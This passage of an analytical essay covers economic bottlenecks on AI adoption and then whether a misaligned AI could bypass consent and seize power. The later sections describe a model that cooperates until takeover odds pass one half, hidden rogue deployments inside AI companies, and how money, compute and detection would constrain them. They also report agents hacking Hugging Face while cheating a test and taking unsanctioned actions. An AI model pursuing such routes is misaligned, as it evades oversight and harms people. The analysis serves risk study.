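The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply this idea to invention. In their model, as Clancy sketches it, new technology depends on a huge number of tasks, all of which must be done. If people work on these tasks side by side, as on an assembly line, and machines take over half of them, the effect depends on what happens to the people they replace. If those people stop working, progress is no faster, because the other tasks take as long as before. If they retrain, each remaining task gets twice as many people and takes half the time.

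The model can explain why a century of automation has not sped up growth. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, which leaves about 1 per cent more people for each task that is left. If inventions also get harder, so that every task needs 1 per cent more work each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at about 2 per cent. Growth would explode only if machines took over tasks much faster, or took over all of them.

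Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used American economic data to look for weak links. They found that within individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. It accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti.

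As machines improve, the tasks still left to people increasingly limit how fast the economy grows. An ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American economic growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year. By the same reasoning, an unlimited supply of software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the economy, would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

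*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Jones adds that weak links may speed up AI's harms while slowing its benefits, because an attacker has to break only one of them.

### When substitution raises the limit

The tenfold limit holds only if nothing can stand in for the slow tasks. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one task can stand in for another. If σ is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of another, just as more X-ray readings can't replace a missing surgeon. If σ is higher, extra work can partly make up for the shortage, as when a firm with too few salespeople improves its website.

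*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a model of this kind to estimate how much partial automation could raise output. In a simple version, AI does a share f of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and everyone who used to do them moves to the tasks that remain. As long as σ is below 1, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ)).

| Share of tasks AI does | No substitution (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) | Easy substitution (σ = 1 or more) |
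|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | No limit |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | No limit |

Besiroglu also argues that output could grow tenfold or a hundredfold even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives output 16 times its original level.

These numbers are upper limits. AI can't do unlimited work because it needs chips and electricity, and people can't all retrain quickly as nurses or electricians. The formula also leaves out machinery and buildings, which helped limit the gain to about fourfold in Davidson's growth model.

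Weak links can also make the eventual change more abrupt. Without substitution, raising AI's share of tasks from 81 to 90 per cent lifts the limit from about 5 times to 10, and another nine points, to 99 per cent, lifts it to 100. Besiroglu therefore expects bottlenecks to delay explosive growth rather than prevent it, with a spurt when AI takes over the last slow tasks. Investors would also have good reason to focus on those tasks, because they would be the most valuable ones left to automate. Clancy replies that this has always been true, and that a century of rising research spending has not made growth accelerate.

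*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that a similar effect can occur inside a firm. Suppose a job has six steps of an hour each, and every handover between a person and AI takes ten minutes of explaining and checking. If AI can do the first three steps, it saves three hours of work and the job needs one handover, which takes ten minutes. If AI can do the first, third and fifth steps, it saves the same three hours, but the job needs five handovers, which take 50 minutes.

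It may then be cheaper to give AI the second and fourth steps too, even if a person would do them better. So an improvement in AI may bring little benefit until it lets AI do several steps in a row, and then bring a lot. Demirer and colleagues found that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

### Whether aligned AI could lawfully remove the obstacles

An aligned system pursues the aims that its developers and users intend. If it were capable enough, it might remove some of the bottlenecks that slow its adoption without breaking any rules. A lack of know-how is probably the easiest bottleneck to remove, because AI could do much of the work of integrating itself into a firm.

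New firms have no old routines to protect, so they could build their work around AI and take customers from slower rivals. Second Thoughts suggests that countries with few regulations could put similar pressure on stricter ones. But new firms can compete this way only where they are free to enter the market. A new clinic still needs licensed doctors, and a company that wants to fly autonomous aircraft still needs approval from the aviation regulator.

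AI could also prepare a thorough permit application in hours instead of months, but the agency would still have to read it. Suppose an office can decide 100 applications a month, and AI raises the number it receives from 100 to 200. The backlog then grows by 100 a month until the office hires more staff, simplifies its rules or uses AI itself. People have to approve each of those changes, so AI would only have moved the consent bottleneck.

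Besiroglu suggests speeding up experiments by running many tests at once. If researchers know that the highest of eight doses works and want to find the lowest one that does, testing one dose at a time and halving the range after each result takes three rounds. Testing the seven uncertain doses together takes only one. But the number of tests rises steeply, and replacing ten such rounds with one would take 1,023 tests. A much richer society might pay for that many tests of rockets or materials. Drug trials also need patients, and measuring what a drug does over three years takes three years, however many patients enroll.

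Besiroglu thinks AI could avoid some experiments by predicting which drugs are toxic or by simulating cars, rockets and chips in detail. If a simulation replaces the slow step in the 100-week project, the tenfold limit no longer applies. Clancy considers much of this speculative, since nobody knows how many experiments AI could safely skip.

Besiroglu and Clancy also disagree about regulation. Besiroglu expects the potential gains from AI to be so large that people will have powerful incentives to abolish or avoid the rules that hold it back. Clancy answers that this assumes AI has already become very powerful, and that people will feel less pressure to change the rules if other bottlenecks keep its benefits modest.

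Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power are "external to those systems", so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also think the limits should be external, because that lets people shape AI's effects after developers have built it. They use air traffic control to show how strongly institutions can resist change: it still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious.

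A cleverer AI design alone would not change a law or finish a trial, but aligned AI could also write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, plan a better trial and draft a simpler regulation. Officials, managers and patients would still have to act on that work, and the air traffic example suggests that they may take decades even when the benefits are clear.

### How long the delay might last

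In 2023 Davidson guessed that takeoff, measured by what AI could do, would last about three years. If AI was aligned, he expected its use to take about ten years to go from 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent. He thought this would take longer because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, workers and organisations threatened by AI would try to block it, and people would be cautious about handing over important decisions even to AI with a good safety record.

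Davidson held this view only weakly, because he saw two ways use could catch up quickly. AI companies might at first keep their best systems for their own research, then release superhuman AI to everyone at once. Such a system might also overcome barriers to its use honestly, for example by persuading regulators that it could cure diseases. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but a regulator who approves a useful and safe product isn't acting against their own interests.

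Even Davidson's ten years would be fast by historical standards. American factories took 20 years to raise electricity's share of their power from 25 to 78 per cent.

Economists' forecasts from 2026 vary widely, even within one paper. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and explosive growth may not become detectable until after 2100. Spread over the years from 2026, the 4 per cent adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

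In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor. Output would then double in less than six years, which is extraordinary but slower than the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. The blog itself forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because its author thinks automation will happen earlier. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

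*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a new model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Clancy's sketch gives a rough idea of how fast. If machines took over 5 per cent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1, and everyone they replaced retrained, the pace of progress would double about every 17 years. At 20 per cent a year, it would double about every three. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because faster progress would use up the easier inventions sooner.

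## Effects that do not wait for general adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, but they don't expect the same delay to protect people from attacks. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". AI companies can also skip most of that process when they use AI in their own research.

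A hospital needs many people's agreement before it can use AI for diagnosis, but a criminal can try to steal its records with AI without anyone's agreement.

A single attacker can also do widespread damage, because the damage depends more on how many targets are vulnerable than on how many people use the tool. A large economic effect needs many users. If 1 per cent of firms adopt a tool that raises their output by a tenth, total output rises by only about 0.1 per cent. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools. An AI agent that fails nineteen times in twenty is no use to a bank, but a criminal who tries it on 1,000 targets still gets into about 50.

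Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' security analyses, criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI to help with cyber operations.

### How fast the early worms spread

The internet worms of the early 2000s show how quickly an attack can spread when nobody has to agree to it. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) found that on 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. At its peak it infected over 2,000 new machines a minute.

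The Slammer worm, released on 25 January 2003, spread far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. Within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90 per cent of the computers it could infect, at least 75,000 in all. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, which led airlines to cancel flights and caused cash machines to fail.

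Worms like these spread along roughly the same logistic curve as new technologies. On that curve, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 6.3 of the early doubling times, which would be nearly four hours for Code Red and 54 seconds for Slammer. Slammer took longer than that because it clogged the networks it was using. Most of the innovations in the study that Manuelli and Seshadri cite took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

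Slow adoption of new software made the damage worse, because it delayed the defence but not the attack. About six months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Slammer used, but the owners of those 75,000 machines had not installed it. Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not respond fast enough to such worms, so defences would have to be automatic.

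Neither worm had much effect on the world economy. Code Red and its later variants cost an estimated 2.6 billion dollars or more, less than a hundredth of one per cent of a year's world output. The two worms are also evidence only of how fast an attack can spread once somebody has built it. AI could change how many people can build one and how many flaws they can choose from.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

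Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the harm depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools became mainly defensive, partly because a company can examine its own systems more closely than an outsider can.

AI has started to help defenders in the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model defensively. The main difficulty then became fixing them quickly enough.

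A fix protects an organisation only after someone writes it and the organisation installs it. A large technology company can do both quickly, but a hospital may have few specialists and may be reluctant to restart equipment that patients depend on. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited. The Code Red worm mostly hit home users and small businesses, although large companies got most of the attention. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI could put poorly defended systems at real risk in hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies.

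Suppose half of the remaining unprotected organisations install a fix in every period of H months. The share still exposed after t months is then

share exposed = 2^(−t/H).

If H is one week for technology companies and three months for hospitals, about 5 per cent of the companies and 79 per cent of the hospitals would still be exposed to an attack one month after the fix appears. These numbers are illustrative, but with a difference like this, AI could make the best-defended organisations safer while leaving others in more danger.

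The history of the internet supports both sides of this argument. People eventually made it much safer without restricting access to computers, through better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset it again.

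Biological attacks face more obstacles than cyberattacks. AI may give an attacker information, but the attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from written instructions. Other people can also block some of these steps. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders and refuse suspicious ones.

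It is uncertain how much protection these obstacles give. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is weaker than having evidence that the models would provide it.

### What a few months' delay would buy

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, finds that the evidence so far largely fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. But Thompson is much more worried about security. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to Thompson reports the argument that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee. Thompson thinks this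 justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Restricting releases is attractive when attacks can spread in minutes. Hospitals can't prepare for an ability that nobody expected, but holding back a model protects them all at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such restrictions would not hold for long. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are widely known and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach for longer, governments would have to restrict models that anyone can download, and perhaps research as well. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation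 of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

They would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security tests of hospitals and schools, reward people who report flaws in their systems, and improve the screening of DNA orders. These defences would also work against attackers who don't use AI, and they would not all fail if somebody found a cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

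A few months' delay could still matter a lot if defenders used it well. The table applies the formula above to hospitals. Attackers get a new AI tool one month after the fixes for the flaws it can exploit, or four months after them if there is a delay.

| Time for half of the exposed hospitals to install a fix | Still exposed, no delay | Still exposed, three months' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 79% | 40% |
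| One month | 50% | 6% |

The delay alone cuts the share of exposed hospitals by about half, and faster patching alone cuts it by about a third. Together, the two measures protect almost all the hospitals. But defenders need access to the new model during the delay, or they may not find the flaws in time to fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, if governments and companies do it well.

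The main weakness of resilience is that it also has to spread. Thousands of organisations would have to find money, hire people and change how they work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect these same requirements to slow AI's economic effects. They admit that the American government has so far done little, and that its many veto points make this kind of policy hard to carry out. Their account of slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to want a delay as well as resilience.

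### AI companies as their own first users

A rule against releasing a model might not stop its developer from using it for research. The American order that shut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 went further, because it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Normally, though, an AI company needs no licence to use a new model internally. A few managers make the decision, and the users are experts who can fix problems themselves. The company also has a strong incentive, because faster research could put it ahead of its rivals. For reasons like these, Davidson expected AI's impact on AI research to follow its capabilities fairly closely, even if the rest of the economy lagged.

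Anthropic's adoption of its own coding tools fits this prediction. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to its main codebase before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. That took about fifteen months, while electric motors took thirty years to go from under 5 to 78 per cent of American factory power. The comparison favours AI, since writing code is only part of the work and Anthropic makes the tool itself. Even so, few other employers have changed how they work so quickly.

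The effect on research is smaller than the increase in code. Anthropic says its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

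METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. During the 11-week assessment, METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before.

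| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 with 2024 |
| Output, as staff estimate it | 4 times | With and without AI, March 2026 |
| Pace at which models improve | About 2 times | Since October 2025 with the previous year and a half |

These figures come from different months and measure different things, but one would expect a large gap between them if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose writing code once took 57 per cent of the time needed to improve a model and is now eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole process is then twice as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 2.3 times as fast.

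Doubling the pace of research would still be a far larger effect than the time AI saves American workers as a whole, which they estimate at 2.1 per cent of their working hours.

Lorica reports, however, that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

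Anthropic has told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's figures can't establish that it will compound, and the low end of their range implies hardly any acceleration.

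OpenAI describes a similar change. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still assign the work and choose which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents could finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs the company's models.

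Some OpenAI researchers ran up bills of as much as 23,000 dollars a day for coding agents. That would pay about 24 people for an eight-hour day at the 119 dollars an hour that *TasteVal* uses for its human experts. Few other employers would let one employee spend that much on a new tool.

### Judgement and computing power

Even an AI company can't speed up every part of its research just by adopting AI. Experiments need computing power, and someone has to choose which ones to run. Better choices partly make up for scarce chips, because a researcher who gets the same result from half the computing time frees the other half for more experiments.

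*TasteVal* compared AI models with the best human attempt at each of eight research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

The models' final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Progress in how quickly the models reach a given result has accelerated sharply since December 2025, but progress in their final scores has not.

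The tasks were also tidier than most research. Each came with a problem to solve and a quick way to score the answer, and each ran on a single chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although with so few tasks this could be chance. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no newly invented components. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

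The models' research judgement seems to be improving, but from a lower level. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. For the best model from five months earlier, the figure was 51 per cent. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 per cent of the time.

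Computing power may be the more lasting limit. Anthropic expects that if AI took over all AI research, the pace would depend on how much computing power was available and how efficiently AI learned to use it. Increases in computing power also make it hard to measure how much AI is helping now. In August 2026 OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, but The Rundown AI points out that the company also had more computing power.

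Other delays are easier for an AI company to remove. When Claude began producing code at Anthropic faster than people could check it, the company introduced an automated reviewer. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service. Anthropic didn't need anyone else's permission to introduce it, whereas Waymo has to convince California's regulator before its cars can return to the freeway.

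Faster AI research does not by itself make other organisations adopt AI faster. In Nelson and Phelps's model, if technology progresses twice as fast and education levels stay the same, the proportional gap between the best technology and the technology in use eventually doubles. Hospitals under cyberattack would feel the effect sooner. If AI finds serious software flaws twice as often, they will have twice as many fixes to install with the same number of staff, unless AI can safely do that work too.

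## Whether a misaligned system could escape the usual delays

Davidson expected the use of aligned AI to lag years behind its abilities, but he expected the impact of misaligned AI to rise faster than its capability. At first, human decisions about where to use AI would limit its impact. But those decisions would no longer limit misaligned systems if they realised that together they could take power from people, and tried to.

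The impact in this argument is on who holds power, and economic output need not jump at the same time. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Most of the delay between AI's capabilities and its effects comes from consent bottlenecks.
2. A misaligned system need not respect them.
3. The remaining bottlenecks would not hold it to a slow pace.

An example shows how steady progress could end in a sudden change of this kind, without any jump in capability. Suppose that for some system, taking power is worth 1, carrying on as instructed is worth 0.5, and a failed attempt is worth nothing because people shut the system down. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth p on average, so the system cooperates until p passes 0.5. If p starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points a year, the system cooperates for five years and then tries to take power, with about a 50% chance of success.

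The example assumes that the system judges its chances well and has time to wait. A system that was overconfident, or that expected its developer to replace it soon, might try earlier and fail, which would warn people.

### How much of the delay depends on consent

The first premise is doubtful for AI's ordinary uses. Factory owners waited for cheap power, farmers waited for better tractors, and a drug trial takes years even if every official supports it.

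If the steps must happen one after another and consent accounts for 40 per cent of a ten-year delay, removing it leaves six years. If consent accounts for 90 per cent, removing it leaves one year. But if engineers can build the equipment while lawyers seek the permits, removing the need for permits might save no time.

However, a system seeking power might not face most of the delays that slow AI in the economy. A company selling AI to hospitals has to fit it into the work of thousands of doctors and find customers who want it. A system trying to gain control of an AI company or a government has neither problem. Davidson's argument therefore depends on whether a system can gain power without being useful to a great many people, not on whether consent explains most of AI's economic delay.

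Some routes to control would still involve the usual delays. *the hugging face attack surprised me* (Cotra, August 2026) describes one that runs through an AI company. Agents first set up a hidden operation on the company's computers. People keep supplying computing power and handing over more work, until the agents control how the company runs and how it develops later systems. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those systems too.

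On this route, the agents rely on people's consent almost to the end, although those people don't know what they are consenting to. The first part could go quickly, because AI companies adopt their own tools fast. The last part requires governments and armies to adopt AI widely, and Davidson expected strong resistance to letting AI run a government. Slow adoption would then give real protection, but much less against a system that could seize what it needed directly.

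### Acting without permission

A misaligned system would bypass a consent bottleneck only if it were also autonomous, capable enough to do so, and pursuing a goal that people's decisions obstruct.

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly affected outsiders who had not agreed to it. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) by LawAI, a legal research institute. In June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government health portal, perhaps the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026). In July, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts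 AI models and data, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

Later that month, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took 19 unsanctioned actions, some of them aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also announced serious failures to contain their agents (LawAI, 2026).

None of these incidents shows an AI system trying to take power. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), rejects the description of the OpenAI agent as rogue, saying that it had a task to do and cheated. AISI had also created unusual conditions by switching off some safeguards and deliberately allowing internet access. It can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and is unsure when the agents understood that they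 were acting on the real world. AISI found no resulting harm, and Booth describes the immediate consequences for Hugging Face as limited.

But Woodward's point does little to weaken the second premise. An agent can ignore other people's decisions without rebelling. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no say, while working on their assigned task. By the definition used here, they were misaligned at least in a narrow sense, because they pursued a high score in a way that OpenAI had not intended.

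A system that ignores the law may still need somebody's agreement at a particular step, and that person can refuse. This happened in the most serious case in AISI's test, when an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It needed a maintainer's approval, and the maintainer refused. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

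The incidents fit poorly with the idea of a system that waits to act until it can win. These agents took large risks for test results, and people found out. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is only partly reassured by this. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and later ones might make more, so Cotra is not sure there will be another warning as clear before it is too late.

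### What would still slow it down

A misaligned system that needed nobody's permission would still need money, computing power and perhaps factories. It would also have to avoid discovery or overcome the people and other AI systems that opposed it.

**Money** limits how much a system can do outside its developer's computers, because it has to earn or steal enough to rent machines instead of using the developer's for free. A hundred operations that each spent 23,000 dollars a day, as some OpenAI researchers did on coding agents, would cost about 840 million dollars a year. A capable system might obtain large sums illegally, as some criminals do, but banks and police look for unusual payments. Falling prices for AI would loosen this limit over time.

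**Computing power** is harder to obtain unnoticed. The best chips are in data centres, where the owners pay for the electricity and can switch the machines off. Computing power also affects how fast a system could improve itself, because experiments need chips. Davidson's best guess was that AI would go from matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year, mainly because so many AI systems could work on the research. But a system that escaped with a hundredth of its developer's computing power would probably fall behind the developer's newer models.

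This gives a misaligned system a reason to stay inside an AI company. The company already has the chips, the money and a plan to build something more capable, which is why Cotra's route begins there.

**Physical production** would most delay a system that aimed to operate without people. It would need robots, power stations and chip factories that could run and repair themselves, and these would take time to build even if it designed them quickly. But a system could take power first and keep people working in the existing factories. Physical limits might then slow what it did with its power without delaying the point of no return.

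Keeping people at work would also be difficult, because workers can strike or sabotage machines. A system that relied on them would need their cooperation, even if it had not needed their consent at the start.

**Detection** has so far been slow, but the response has been quick. AISI's agents began acting outside their task on 25 July 2026. The institute noticed on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The Australian breach happened in June but became public only in September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

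The time a misaligned system has before anyone discovers it matters more than the hour after discovery. An operation that doubled in size every day would be eight times as large after three days and about a thousand times as large after ten, if it could find enough computers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months. The companies gave METR unusual access, but they could remove details and could have withdrawn without public notice.

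**Human opposition** depends on people knowing that something is wrong, and the laws that require AI developers to tell them are weak. According to LawAI's summary, California's law requires developers to report four kinds of incident, but three of them count only if somebody has already suffered physical harm or, for one of the three, if the damage reaches a billion dollars. European law is broader on some readings, but LawAI says OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the European regulator.

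Changing such laws takes time, so slow institutions can delay the defences against a misaligned system more than they delay the system itself. But governments can also move quickly, as the US government did in June 2026 with its order against two of Anthropic's models.

Kokotajlo thinks that instead of defeating its opponents openly, a misaligned system would only need to make sure nobody powerful listened to them, since its position would then improve with time. When he wrote, the people worried about such systems were a small group of researchers and bloggers, and many respected people already disagreed with them. But after the incidents of 2026, a member of Congress gave the keynote at LawAI's discussion of them, and California ordered a review of its reporting law, so a system would now have more people to persuade.

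**Rival AI systems** could be the most effective limit, because they can work as fast as the attacker. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that after the July attack, the head of Hugging Face called for every defender to have broad access to AI, and OpenAI argued that its most capable models could help security teams find and fix weaknesses at machine speed. Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai in its own defence, according to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

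This works only if the defending systems are willing to defend. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face attack together, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Copies of one model may share its faults, so they could be poor guards against one another. Models from different companies would probably be better guards. Kokotajlo doubts that even rivalry between systems would save people, because European empires fought one another while conquering other continents, and misaligned systems with different aims might all want to silence the people calling for safeguards.

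The third premise is therefore plausible for a system inside a leading AI company and much weaker for one outside. The main limits on a system inside are discovery and other AI systems, while a system outside also has to find money and chips and compete with developers that have far more of both.

### Obedient and disobedient systems compared

An autonomous system can avoid some delays without being misaligned. LawAI expects AI to make complying with regulations much cheaper, because a large part of the work is collecting and summarising information. But if a rule requires a company to wait several months before releasing a model, better AI can't shorten the wait. A misaligned system might ignore that rule, while an obedient one would have to follow it.

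| Bottleneck | What it rests on | Could a misaligned system bypass it? | Could an autonomous but obedient one? | What would still limit the misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and waiting periods | Officials and laws | Yes, by acting illegally | No, but it could speed up the paperwork | Discovery and enforcement |
| Managers' and customers' choices | People deciding to use AI | Often, if its plan needs no customers | No, but it could offer a better product | Any step that needs a person's approval |
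| Know-how and old routines | Skills and organisation | Largely, since it need not reorganise firms | Largely, once a firm agrees | Its own mistakes in unfamiliar settings |
| Demand | What people want to buy | Yes, unless it has to earn money | No | The need for income |
| Money | Earnings, loans or investors | Partly, by theft or fraud | No, it has to earn or receive it | Banks, police and running costs |
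| Computing power | Chips and electricity | Partly, by using machines without permission | No, but it could use them more efficiently | Owners who can switch machines off |
| Factories and equipment | Materials, machines and labour | No, though it could seize existing ones | No, but it could plan them better | Construction time and workers' cooperation |
| Slow experiments | How long natural processes take | Only the safety rules, not the duration | Partly, through simulation and simultaneous tests | The duration itself |

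The largest differences are in the rows that depend on permission. An obedient system that knew how to reorganise a hospital in a week would still wait for the hospital's managers to approve the plan. Neither kind of system can make a three-year process finish in a day, so misalignment alone would not bring the rapid economic growth that obedient AI had failed to bring. But it could cause a sudden loss of control, even if factories had hardly changed.

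### The precedent of the conquistadors

In at least one historical case, power changed hands long before output grew. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Kokotajlo uses this case to argue that a conqueror can start with a modest advantage and build on it, sometimes faster than a better product can take over a market.

By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans. Kokotajlo thinks the rest of the world had by then lost most of its chance to prevent European dominance. World output was still growing roughly on its old trend, and in his account it sped up only around 1850, at least 150 years too late to serve as a warning.

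Christiano compared a slow AI takeoff to an industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 329 years from the fall of the Aztec capital to 1850 would shrink to between about 3 and 33 years. If AI followed this pattern, power could shift well before growth sped up, even in a takeoff Christiano would call slow.

The precedent has serious weaknesses. Cortés conquered Mexico with several hundred Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, whose people had their own reasons to hate the Aztecs. An AI system might also find human allies, such as a political faction that expected to benefit. But then it would depend on their consent, and they could change sides.

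Smallpox also reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac. The Spaniards had not planned the epidemic, and many of them were immune from childhood exposure. Nothing comparable would automatically weaken an AI system's opponents.

A misaligned system would also begin on its opponents' computers, using electricity they could switch off, whereas Cortés didn't depend on Aztec equipment. Cortés is famous because he won, and looking only at successful conquests makes quick victories seem more likely than they were. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived.

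Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies and says it isn't clear what the historical equivalent of misaligned AI would be. The case is good evidence that control can change hands before output changes, but weak evidence about how quickly this happens, since Mexico fell in two years while European dominance of the oceans took around two centuries.

### Control without alignment

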